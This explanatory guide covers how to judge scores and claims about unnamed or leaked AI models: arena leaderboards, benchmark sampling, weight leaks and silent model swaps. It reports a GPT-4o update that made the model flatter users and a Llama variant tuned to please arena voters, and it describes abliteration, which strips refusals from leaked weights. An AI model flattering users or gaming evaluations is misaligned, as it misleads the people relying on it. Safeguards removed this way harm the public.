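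LMArena said that the 112% gain could not show what would happen in the arena, because it was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human voters. The study used ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. But that correlation came from other models, and a model trained on arena conversations might improve more on ArenaHard than it would with human voters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the data helps, but weak evidence of how much.

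### Arena's rules in late 2026

In its first change, published in May 2025, LMArena called a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten variants at the same time (LMArena, 2025). The score stayed provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, the arena introduced a "preliminary" mark that applies to every model with an earlier anonymous test, even if the company tested only one variant.

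Under the policy in force in October 2026, Arena still uses this mark and removes it after "enough" new votes, but it no longer specifies a number. Arena also requires a minimum of 1,000 votes for a rating, a third of what the 2025 policy usually required, so random error at that minimum is about 1.7 times as large.

New votes reduce the advantage of a lucky test. If the best of ten identical models starts 17 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes on the released model should cut the excess to about six points, assuming Arena counts old and new votes together. Discarding the old votes would remove the excess completely. Arena has done this for other models. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

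Arena did not adopt the study's two main proposals. Companies may still test as many variants as the system can handle, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, Arena publishes a model's score only if the company releases the model and it meets Arena's requirements. Leaderboard readers therefore can't tell whether a company chose its model from two candidates or 50. Arena also sells evaluations to AI labs, which gives it a financial reason to keep their failures confidential.

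Arena added GLM-5.3-Flash to its web development leaderboard on August 26, 2026, the same day Z.ai said Ox Alpha was its model. Either the model collected at least 1,000 votes within hours, or Arena had begun testing it before the announcement. Readers should check whether a launch-day score is marked preliminary.

### Llama 4 Maverick

If an arena tests a different version of a model from the one released, collecting more votes won't make the score accurate for the released version. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the arena ranked a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which differed from the one people could download from Hugging Face. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the ranked model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference".

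The label "Experimental" was a clue that Meta had changed the model, but readers could not tell from it what the changes were. Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training models, described one difference. When asked the time, the ranked version produced several bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer. Surge AI argued that arena voters reward answers that look impressive, and said it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it had checked.

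That percentage deserves some caution because Surge AI has a commercial interest in other ways of judging models, and because Chiang and colleagues had found good agreement between arena voters and experts. But the operators themselves confirmed the main point, that Meta had adapted the ranked model to please voters.

The arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers. They also added the downloadable version to the arena and promised to update their policy. The original score may have been accurate for the experimental model, but a developer who downloaded Maverick because of that score got a different model, which the arena had not yet rated.

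Arena's current policy addresses this problem only for scores published before a model's launch. For these, the developer must promise in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. Arena removes the score if the two turn out to differ, but the policy includes no method for detecting a difference, which would be difficult with a closed model.

Changing a model's instructions can also change its score, even if the weights stay the same. The April 2026 version of the policy let a company choose the system prompt for a public model in the arena, so a score from that spring may come from a model with instructions that ordinary customers never had. The October version no longer mentions this option.

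### Eight tasks out of ten

Tests with right and wrong answers don't depend on voters' taste, but people often run them on too few tasks. In an early test, Ox Alpha solved eight of ten tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. It solved about 63% of the full set of 113.

Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of original tasks from 91 open-source software projects. A model works on each task without internet access, and a program then checks whether the resulting software behaves correctly. The tasks are long, so it is tempting to try only a few.

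The two results for Ox Alpha don't contradict each other:

| Test | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 80% | about 49% to 94% |
| 113 tasks | about 63% | about 54% to 71% |

The interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. A score of eight out of ten is consistent with a model that solves half of such tasks and with one that solves nearly all of them. A model with a true rate of 63% would solve at least eight of ten randomly chosen tasks 22% of the time.

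Public previews make lucky results easy to find. If ten people each gave that model ten random tasks, there would be a more than 90% chance that at least one of them would see eight or more successes. People are more likely to share surprising results than ordinary ones, which has the same effect as a lab publishing its best variant. Contract terms that discourage users from publishing results could make the published ones even less representative.

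Running the same ten tasks again would show how much the model's performance varies between attempts, but those tasks might still be easier than the other 103. The official DeepSWE leaderboard runs the full set four times for each model configuration, which addresses both the variation between attempts and the choice of tasks. The 452 attempts are still less informative than 452 different tasks would be.

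ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026) rightly called the early results promising but advised against firm conclusions about the model's rank. Even the full result leaves a 17-percentage-point range of plausible true rates, so another model that scored 67% on the same tasks would not clearly be better.

A large benchmark can also mark correct answers as wrong. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the best-known programming tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore lose more points to bad tests than the six points the best score had gained in the previous six months.

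Ox Alpha's maker is now known, but its results may not apply to the model now on sale. ChinaTechNews called Ox Alpha a "preview" of GLM-5.3-Flash. Yicai Global reported that Z.ai had developed Ox Alpha before launching it under the new name, which sounds more like the same model. Neither outlet said that the weights were identical, and Z.ai changed at least the context window before launch. Testers can run all 113 tasks on the finished model because Z.ai published its weights, but they can no longer run them on the preview.

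### A checklist for any score from an unnamed model

1. Ask the lab whether the tested checkpoint is the one it sells, and whether the system prompt and reasoning settings are the same. If it doesn't answer, treat the score as a result for a different model and test the product again.
2. Find out how many versions the lab tested and whether it published all the scores. If it won't say, don't rely on an arena lead of less than about 25 points.
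3. Look up the number of votes or tasks and work out the margin of error. For an arena rating, double 347 and divide by the square root of the number of votes. For a benchmark, enter the successes and attempts into a calculator for a "Wilson interval", the kind used above for Ox Alpha.
4. Check whether the arena marks the score as preliminary, and look again a few weeks after the release.
5. Find out who chose the tasks, and whether they chose them before seeing any results. A full benchmark or a random sample is better than a handful of favorites.
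6. Check how the tester counted failed requests. Many requests failed in Batzoglou's test of Ox Alpha, for example. Leaving out the failures measures the model's reasoning, while counting them measures the service that a customer would have received.
7. Make sure the rival models had the same tasks, tools and time limits. A programming model can score higher simply because the tester gave it better software to work with.
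8. Save the prompts, answers and settings from your own tests during the preview. After the reveal, run the same tasks on the finished model and look at the ones where the result changed.

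## Weights posted without notice and weights that leak

Outsiders can no longer test an anonymous preview after the lab closes it, but weights that reach the public as files stay available. These files sometimes come without any explanation of what they are. Some labs deliberately post weights this way. Other weights leak through a researcher, a customer or a premature upload.

### How a bare link or upload works

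In September 2023, the French startup Mistral AI released its first language model, Mistral 7B, through a magnet link, a line of text that starts a download over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users get pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. The link, preserved on a Hugging Face page from the time, *mistral-7B-v0.1*, contains a string of 40 letters and digits, the name of the download, and the addresses of servers that help users find each other.

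The 40-character string is a hash of a description of the files. The description lists their names, their sizes and a separate hash for every piece. A download then works like this:

1. The user's program looks for other people who are sharing files under that hash.
2. It gets the description from one of them and checks that it produces the same hash.
3. It downloads the pieces from several people at once and throws away any piece that doesn't match the description.
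4. It passes finished pieces on to other users.

Everyone who uses the link therefore gets exactly the files its creator shared. The hash doesn't show who the creator is or what the files contain. People trusted Mistral's link because it came from Mistral's account on X.

A lab can also upload the weights to Hugging Face, normally with the tokenizer, a configuration file with the model's dimensions, and a README page that explains how the model was trained and tested, how to use it, and what it does badly. In a bare upload, the README is empty or missing, but users can still see which account posted the files and when. Hugging Face can remove the files, whereas no company can remove a torrent. According to a guide quoted by 404 Media, anyone with a torrent's link can find the files "as long as a single seeder remains online" (a seeder is a person who shares a complete copy).

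### Mistral's links and DeepSeek's upload

The *mistral-7B-v0.1* page shows how much early users had to guess. Its writer knew the number of layers (32) and the vocabulary size (32,000 tokens) from the configuration file. But the writer described the training data as "potentially" up to 8 trillion tokens, based on a post on X, and the way to run the model as "probably" similar to Meta's Llama 2.

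Users also had to find out for themselves what the model would refuse. The researcher Paul Röttger published examples of its harmful answers, and 404 Media reported that it gave detailed instructions for murder. Mistral then added a note to its release page saying that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism". Anyone who had downloaded the model earlier and never returned to the page would have missed it.

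Mistral did the same with a larger model, Mixtral, on December 8, 2023. It posted a link to 87 gigabytes of files "with no additional context" and published a full description three days later, according to Willison (2023), in *Mixtral of experts*. Until then, the main documentation was the download's name, "Mixtral-8x7b-32kseqlen". The name suggested a mixture of experts, a model divided into parts of which only some work on each token. People could work out from the file size that the experts shared some of their weights, because eight separate models of 7 billion weights would have 56 billion in all, and 87 gigabytes holds only about 45 billion at the usual two bytes per weight.

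Mistral's later description of Mixtral gave the license, Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. It also said that in Mistral's own tests, Mixtral beat the largest version of Llama 2 on most benchmarks and ran six times as fast. By then outsiders had had the weights for three days and could check these results.

Posting only a link brought Mistral good publicity. Google had launched its Gemini models the same week with a demonstration video that critics called staged, and VentureBeat contrasted the two releases. Gizmodo quoted an admirer who was pleased to get "just a torrent with the model files" and thought Mistral understood engineers. BitTorrent also reduced Mistral's distribution costs, because downloaders passed the files to one another.

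By April 2024, posting a raw link had become Mistral's "standard operating procedure", Willison (2024) wrote in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*. Mixtral-8x22b was a 281-gigabyte download, and at first people had only rumors about how much text it could take in.

DeepSeek's upload of March 24, 2025 left a shorter gap. The new version of its V3 model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, appeared on Hugging Face with an empty README and no announcement, and Willison was the first to report it, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025). The files totaled 641 gigabytes, and Willison noted the same day that a developer had the model running on a Mac within hours.

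DeepSeek had already made the license clear by replacing V3's custom terms with the MIT license, which allows almost any use, but it had not explained how the new model differed from the old one. DeepSeek (2025) supplied some of this information in a notice dated March 25, which listed better reasoning, web-page coding and use of tools. Its benchmark claims included a rise from 75.9 to 81.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, as reported in The Stack's *DeepSeek floats out update of LLM amidst AI datacentre bubble fears*. The short gap before the notice and the model's plain name make the release look more like a routine update than a publicity stunt.

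Going one to three days without a README is mostly an inconvenience for developers. The delay matters more for safety, because a warning published afterwards can't reach everyone who has the files.

### The LLaMA leak

When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers, whom it approved case by case. It argued that closed models kept researchers from learning how such systems work and from fixing their faults.

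The restriction lasted about a week. On March 3 somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to a copy of The Verge's report, *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. One researcher, Matthew DiFerrante, confirmed that the leaked files matched the official ones. Someone also proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the torrent to its download instructions.

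The person who posted the torrent, "llamanon", had left a unique identifier in the files. Analytics India Magazine described it as a code for tracing leaks, but noted that the torrent was still available days later and that Meta seemed to have taken no action. A tracing code can help a company find out who leaked its files and may deter others from leaking, but it doesn't remove copies already in circulation.

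Meta kept its policy. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that Meta still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

Other developers built on LLaMA within weeks. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training the smallest version to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples written with an OpenAI model. LMSYS trained Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and soon afterwards opened the arena.

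LMSYS respected Meta's terms by publishing only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these differences to a copy of LLaMA. They were supposed to get that copy from Meta, but one from the torrent worked just as well.

University researchers could apply to Meta for access, so some of this work did not depend on the leak. Hobbyists usually could not get the weights this way, and llama.cpp did not include them, so it was of little use to hobbyists without the torrent.

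On June 6 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because they feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023). They asked how Meta had assessed the risk, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. A press release from Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), said that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal".

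In the letter's example, LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused to. This was a fair criticism of what Meta had given out, but the leak had not removed any refusals. LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had never trained to refuse requests, so an approved researcher would have got the same note.

The following month Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for public download under a license that allowed most commercial use.

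### The "miqu" leak

In late January 2024 an unknown user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it spread on 4chan. The Decoder reported that early testers found it as good as Mixtral or better in most tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it. Some people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the files smaller but loses some accuracy.

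VentureBeat reported that some users suspected Mistral itself had leaked this model, because the company had released models without explanation before. When a lab regularly posts download links without explanation, real leaks are harder to recognize.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days, writing on X that it came from "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The model was an old one that Mistral had built from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers, and the leaked copy was quantized and watermarked. Such a watermark is a hidden mark that can link a copy to the customer who received it. Mensch did not say how the watermark worked or whether it had identified the employee.

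Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face titled *Might consider attribution* instead of demanding that the site remove the files. In the replies, one user asked whether the leaker had escaped the watermark by quantizing the model. Another answered that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantized. Users also reported that people had converted the files back to a 16-bit format several times. Conversion does not restore the lost precision, but it makes the model easier to train further.

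People who replied disagreed about what Mistral should do next. Several asked it to publish the original weights, since the leak had already happened. One called the model stolen and pointed out that an early test version might have faults nobody outside the company knew about. Mistral lost little by being relaxed about the leak, because the model was old and the company had made good progress since. A company whose best product had leaked would have far more reason to pursue the copies.

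### Early uploads and rumored leaks in 2025 and 2026

Some leaks only make a planned release public early. Shortly before OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, developers found Hugging Face repositories with names such as "yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b". Some of the accounts involved belonged to OpenAI staff, and the repositories soon disappeared, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*.

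A leaked configuration file described a model with 128 experts, four of them active at a time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), dated August 5, gives the same numbers for the larger model. The leak did OpenAI little harm beyond spoiling the surprise. OpenAI seems to have found the episode funny, since a sample on its release page shows the model searching the web more than 27 times for leaked details about its own experts.

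In March 2026, an accidental data leak revealed a model that Anthropic was testing with early customers, and the company then acknowledged the model and called it a "step change" in capabilities (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The same month, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither leak included weights, so a competitor could learn about Anthropic's plans, but nobody could run the model.

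Online discussions often blur this difference. In early November 2026, a Hugging Face user called burner22 posted what was supposedly an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion weights. 凤凰网 reported the leak as fact in the headline of *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), but conceded further down that nobody had independently verified that the weights were Anthropic's. It then described how important they would be if real.

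The same article reported that an entry for "claude-fable-5-5" appeared in the catalog of Microsoft's cloud service on October 13 and disappeared a day later. Such an entry may mean that a company is preparing a product, or only that someone made a mistake in the catalog.

### What a leak changes

After a leak, the maker can ask websites to delete the files, but it can't reach copies on private computers. Groups of volunteers now try to preserve such copies. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models as magnet links that "can never be taken down", but a torrent stops working when the last person stops sharing it. Another group, LibreAGI, tries to prevent this by giving members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy remains, according to *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Obscure leaked models may still disappear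 because nobody bothers to keep them, though famous ones are permanent in practice.

License terms are hard to enforce once weights leak. LLaMA's license limited it to research, but the people who downloaded the torrent had not signed anything, and Meta did not know who they were. An identifiable company still has reason to be careful about building a product on a model like miqu, because it has no license from Mistral and Llama 2's terms may also apply.

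License terms can also get lost when people copy files in good faith. *LibreAGI* found that the group's catalog listed four versions of a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, although their original pages said the base model's license applied. Someone who trusted the catalog could break the real license without knowing.

Safeguards a lab runs on its own servers do not come with the weights. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so anyone who stole them would have a Mythos-class model without the vetting or Fable's safeguards.

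A model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of its weights, so it survives a leak, but users can remove it. They can train the model further on examples in which it complies, or use "abliteration", which finds the pattern in the model's internal signals associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Of the 33 models in LibreAGI's public catalog at the end of November 2026, 23 had been abliterated.

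OpenAI noted in the gpt-oss model card that attackers could retrain the models. Before publishing the weights, it therefore retrained the larger model, trying to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result. A lab whose weights leak may have tested the model only with its safeguards in place.

Nobody is responsible for updating a leaked model either. If Mistral had found a serious fault in miqu, it would have had no list of users to warn and no official page for posting a corrected version. The quantized copies, the copies converted back to 16 bits, and the models people had trained from them would each have needed a separate fix.

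### Did the LLaMA leak do harm?

People immediately disagreed about the LLaMA leak. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," according to *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. Ladish blamed Meta for sharing the model at all. He and, later, the senators saw the leak as a predictable security failure, given how many people had the files.

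Others welcomed wider access for much the same reasons Meta had given for sharing the model with researchers. With the weights, people outside a few large companies could study a strong language model, find its faults and try to repair them.

The evidence of benefit is easier to see. Alpaca, Vicuna and llama.cpp all appeared in March 2023, and researchers and hobbyists built on them for years. But some of this would have happened under Meta's approval system, and Llama 2 made the rest possible four months later. The leak therefore mostly let the work happen sooner and gave access to people whom Meta would have turned away.

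Harm is harder to trace, because a phishing email has no label showing which model wrote it, and a criminal in 2023 could also have used ChatGPT or written the email by hand. The senators' letter described what LLaMA could do and what the senators feared, but it did not document a wave of fraud caused by the model. The lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that the leak was not a disaster, since most misuse would have gone unnoticed.

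Later counts show how quickly people strip the safeguards from any weights they can get. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. By July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or similar, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Hugging Face removed one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

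These figures count available models, many of which are variations on a few originals. In LibreAGI's catalog, 30 of the 33 models come from Alibaba's Qwen family. ThreatDown, which sells protection against such threats, says the models it tracked did not cause the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Labs published most of the originals on purpose, so someone who wants an unrestricted model no longer needs a leak. The leak of an average model therefore adds little danger now.

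The outcome of the 2023 LLaMA leak is very weak evidence of what would happen if one of the strongest closed models leaked. LLaMA could write a convincing scam letter, whereas OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical". Safeguards on OpenAI's servers would not restrain a stolen copy.

Labs have started to accept delays for this reason. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*). He added that no security incident had prompted the delay, but critics quoted in the same coverage suspected commercial motives. Better security cannot protect weights that have already been stolen, and the delay suggests that Anthropic did not consider its existing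 protection good enough for the next model.

### How to check an alleged leak

The first precaution is to treat the files as unsafe. Weights in the common "safetensors" format are only numbers, but some older formats can run code when a user opens them, and many repositories include programs. In April 2026 attackers put password-stealing software on Hugging Face in repositories that imitated real models. The instructions in burner22's *numbat*, the alleged Anthropic model, include a setting that lets the repository's code run on the user's computer. Anyone who tries such a model should use an isolated machine with no passwords or private files.

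**A statement from the maker** is the best evidence when it exists. Mensch's post, for example, ended the argument about miqu. But a lab's silence is not confirmation, since many companies refuse to comment on rumors.

If the maker has released official files, users can compare their SHA-256 hashes with those of the suspicious files. A hash is a code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one byte changes. *LibreAGI* describes a check in which the sizes and hashes of all 33 models in a catalog matched the originals on Hugging Face. The catalog's digital signature was also valid, but the key for checking it came from the same website. An intruder who took over the site could replace both, so users can save the key now and compare it later to detect a swap.

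Hashes can show that a copy of a model is faithful, but not if the maker has never released the model, because there is no original to compare it with.

If the suspected maker offers related models as a service, testers can compare those models' token counts with the leaked tokenizer's, as testers did with Ox Alpha. A forger would struggle to match the counts if the maker had never published its vocabulary, though a mismatch would not rule the maker out.

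A tester can run the model and compare its outputs with those of the supposed maker's known models. Close agreement on unusual questions is good evidence of a shared origin, though a forger could train an open model to imitate another company's style. Genuine weights may also fail to match, because an early checkpoint may behave quite differently from a finished product.

The claim on Burner22's page looks technical but is nearly impossible to test. The first argument is the name "Numbat", which appears in a comment in the Claude Code source that leaked in March. That comment had been public for more than seven months before the upload, so a forger would have known the name too. Another argument is that the design is what one would expect of Anthropic's next model, but any careful guess would fit that description.

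The remaining arguments are that the files fit together, the number formats are valid, and the sizes add up. The sizes do add up. In the 4-bit format that the page describes, 16 weights take nine bytes, so 7.72 terabytes hold about 13.7 trillion weights. Hugging Face's counter shows only 6.8 trillion, probably because the format packs two weights into each byte. But correctly sized files filled with random numbers would pass all of these checks.

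The page also responds in advance to requests for a demonstration. It says that the model is a raw checkpoint, which would not talk like Claude, and that just holding it takes about 85 of Amazon's AI chips, a requirement very few people could meet.

A less demanding test is to check a single file of about 10 gigabytes for the statistical patterns that training leaves in weights and that random numbers lack. The tester should also compare the file with the weights of large open models, in case someone copied and rearranged them. Finding trained weights that match no public model would make the claim worth taking seriously, though it still wouldn't show that they came from Anthropic. Until someone reports such a result or Anthropic confirms the leak, it is sensible to assume that numbat is a fake.

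## Changing the model behind a product without saying so

A company that offers a model through an app or an API can replace the model, compress it, give it new instructions or send some requests to a different one, all under the same name. Because the company keeps the files, users can't check with a hash that they are unchanged, as they could with a downloaded model.

### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot in February 2023. According to Neowin (2023), the company would at first say only that the chatbot used Microsoft's "Prometheus" model and an unnamed next-generation one. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, and Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, confirmed the same day that Bing was running on a version adapted for search. Microsoft wrote in a blog post, quoted by Fortune (2023), that anyone who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had "already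 experienced an early version of this powerful model".

Bing's users knew they were talking to a new AI system run by Microsoft, but they did not know which model it used. When the chatbot behaved badly, outsiders therefore could not tell whether the cause was OpenAI's model or what Microsoft had built around it. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

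Some people in India had used an early form of the model even before that. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had begun an unannounced test there in 2022 (Roose, 2024). The main source was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. He said some OpenAI employees believed the new version of Bing in the test contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such models before release. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for GPT-4. But Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had started the Indian test without the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop the wider rollout.

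Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he withdrew the denial and said that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. (A "flight" is Microsoft's word for a trial on some of its users.) He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board approved it later. The syndicated copy in the NZ Herald still has only the denial, so its readers would think Microsoft disputes the story.

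In April 2026 The New Yorker added that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. This fits Kokotajlo's account only if someone at OpenAI knew about the plan before the board did.

Microsoft confirmed the central facts after first denying them, so they are well established. In his statement as Roose quotes it, Shaw doesn't give the number of users or describe what they saw. Semafor criticized Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned there. Reports from 2022 of odd behavior could have warned people who tried the preview in 2023.

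### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also replace a model that people already know by name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness, and the name stayed the same. In April 2025 one update made the model flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

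| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | Published the detailed explanation |

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment, and suspected that several changes that had each looked good alone had together increased the flattery.

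The update passed the tests OpenAI required before a launch because none of them measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, possibly because people enjoy flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Someone who asked ChatGPT for advice about a marriage or an illness that weekend had no reason to trust it less than they had the week before.

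OpenAI then promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", and to list their known limitations. Further down the same page, it promises only to try to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT, which leaves OpenAI to decide which changes are meaningful. Neither version mentions the API, or the small trials in which some users get a new model before everyone else.

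OpenAI also promised to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions. That policy would probably have prevented this incident. An announcement would have helped users connect the odd answers with the update, but would not have prevented the incident by itself.

### When the servers are at fault

Answers can get worse even if nobody touches the model. In August 2025 users began to complain about Claude, and Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

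| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From September 4 |
| Faulty setting | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, and obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | Late August | The system sometimes dropped the most likely next token | September 4 to 12, depending on the model |

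The server mix-up affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but it grew unnoticed. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic among its servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16% for an hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing.

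Anthropic's regular tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Because each fault had different symptoms on different systems, the complaints did not point to one cause.

On September 12, Anthropic said in a notice in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. It published a full explanation on September 17, 43 days after the first fault began. The explanation was unusually detailed, and Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers actually use.

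Many users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify that claim, although the faults the company described would explain the complaints.

### Hidden instructions and redirected requests

A new system prompt can change a model's behavior as much as new weights can. In three incidents in 2025, an altered prompt shaped the answers Grok gave users on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

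A host can also redirect requests for one model to another. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model about twice the size. Six days earlier, it had redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1. In both cases, customers used a model name that specified a version and got answers from a different model.

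Together AI recorded both redirections in its public changelog, so only customers who didn't read it would have missed them. A redirection keeps customers' software running, whereas an error would stop it. But customers would notice an error the same day, and they may use a different model for months without noticing that its answers have changed slightly. When OpenRouter shut down Quasar Alpha, it returned an error instead of redirecting requests.

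In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) matched the Mistral redirection to a change their monitoring had detected. They also saw DeepSeek-V3-0324 change at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and thought those companies might have made a similar swap, but they had no changelog to confirm it.

### A change in behavior or a loss of ability?

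In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had given the two versions different names, so the comparison was not evidence of a silent change under one name, though many people took it as proof that OpenAI had quietly made the model worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the model's behavior had changed, but not necessarily its ability. In one of the tests, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and every number in the original study was prime. A model that can't work out the answer but usually guesses "prime" would get nearly full marks. If an update makes it guess "not prime" instead, its score collapses even though its ability to identify primes hasn't changed.

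A change in behavior could still be a nuisance for people who had built products on GPT-4. A program that expects the word "prime" has to handle a different answer, whatever caused the change. Testers should therefore check separately whether the answers have changed and whether they have become worse. Statistical tests can detect a change without anyone having to mark the answers. Finding out whether the answers are worse requires tasks with known solutions or people to judge the results.

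### How to test for a silent change

A single changed answer proves nothing, because most services choose words partly at random and may reply differently to the same prompt a minute later. A tester needs many answers from before and after the suspected change:

1. Write 20 to 25 prompts that resemble the product's real work, and keep them fixed.
2. Fix the settings too, including the model name, the system prompt, the maximum length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.
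3. Send every prompt ten times and save all the answers with the date.
4. Repeat the whole procedure later with the same prompts and settings.
5. Calculate a number that measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
6. Mix the old and new answers to each prompt, deal them at random into two new sets, and calculate the number again. Do this 1,000 times.

The last step shows how large a difference luck alone can produce. If the real difference is larger than 990 of the 1,000 shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The p-value is the share of shuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one, here 1%.

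Frequent testing requires a strict threshold for raising an alarm. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. At a rate of 0.1%, it should raise fewer than one every two years, but it will also miss more small changes.

The tester has to collect the first set of answers before anything seems wrong, because the old model may no longer be available after a silent change.

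### The maximum mean discrepancy

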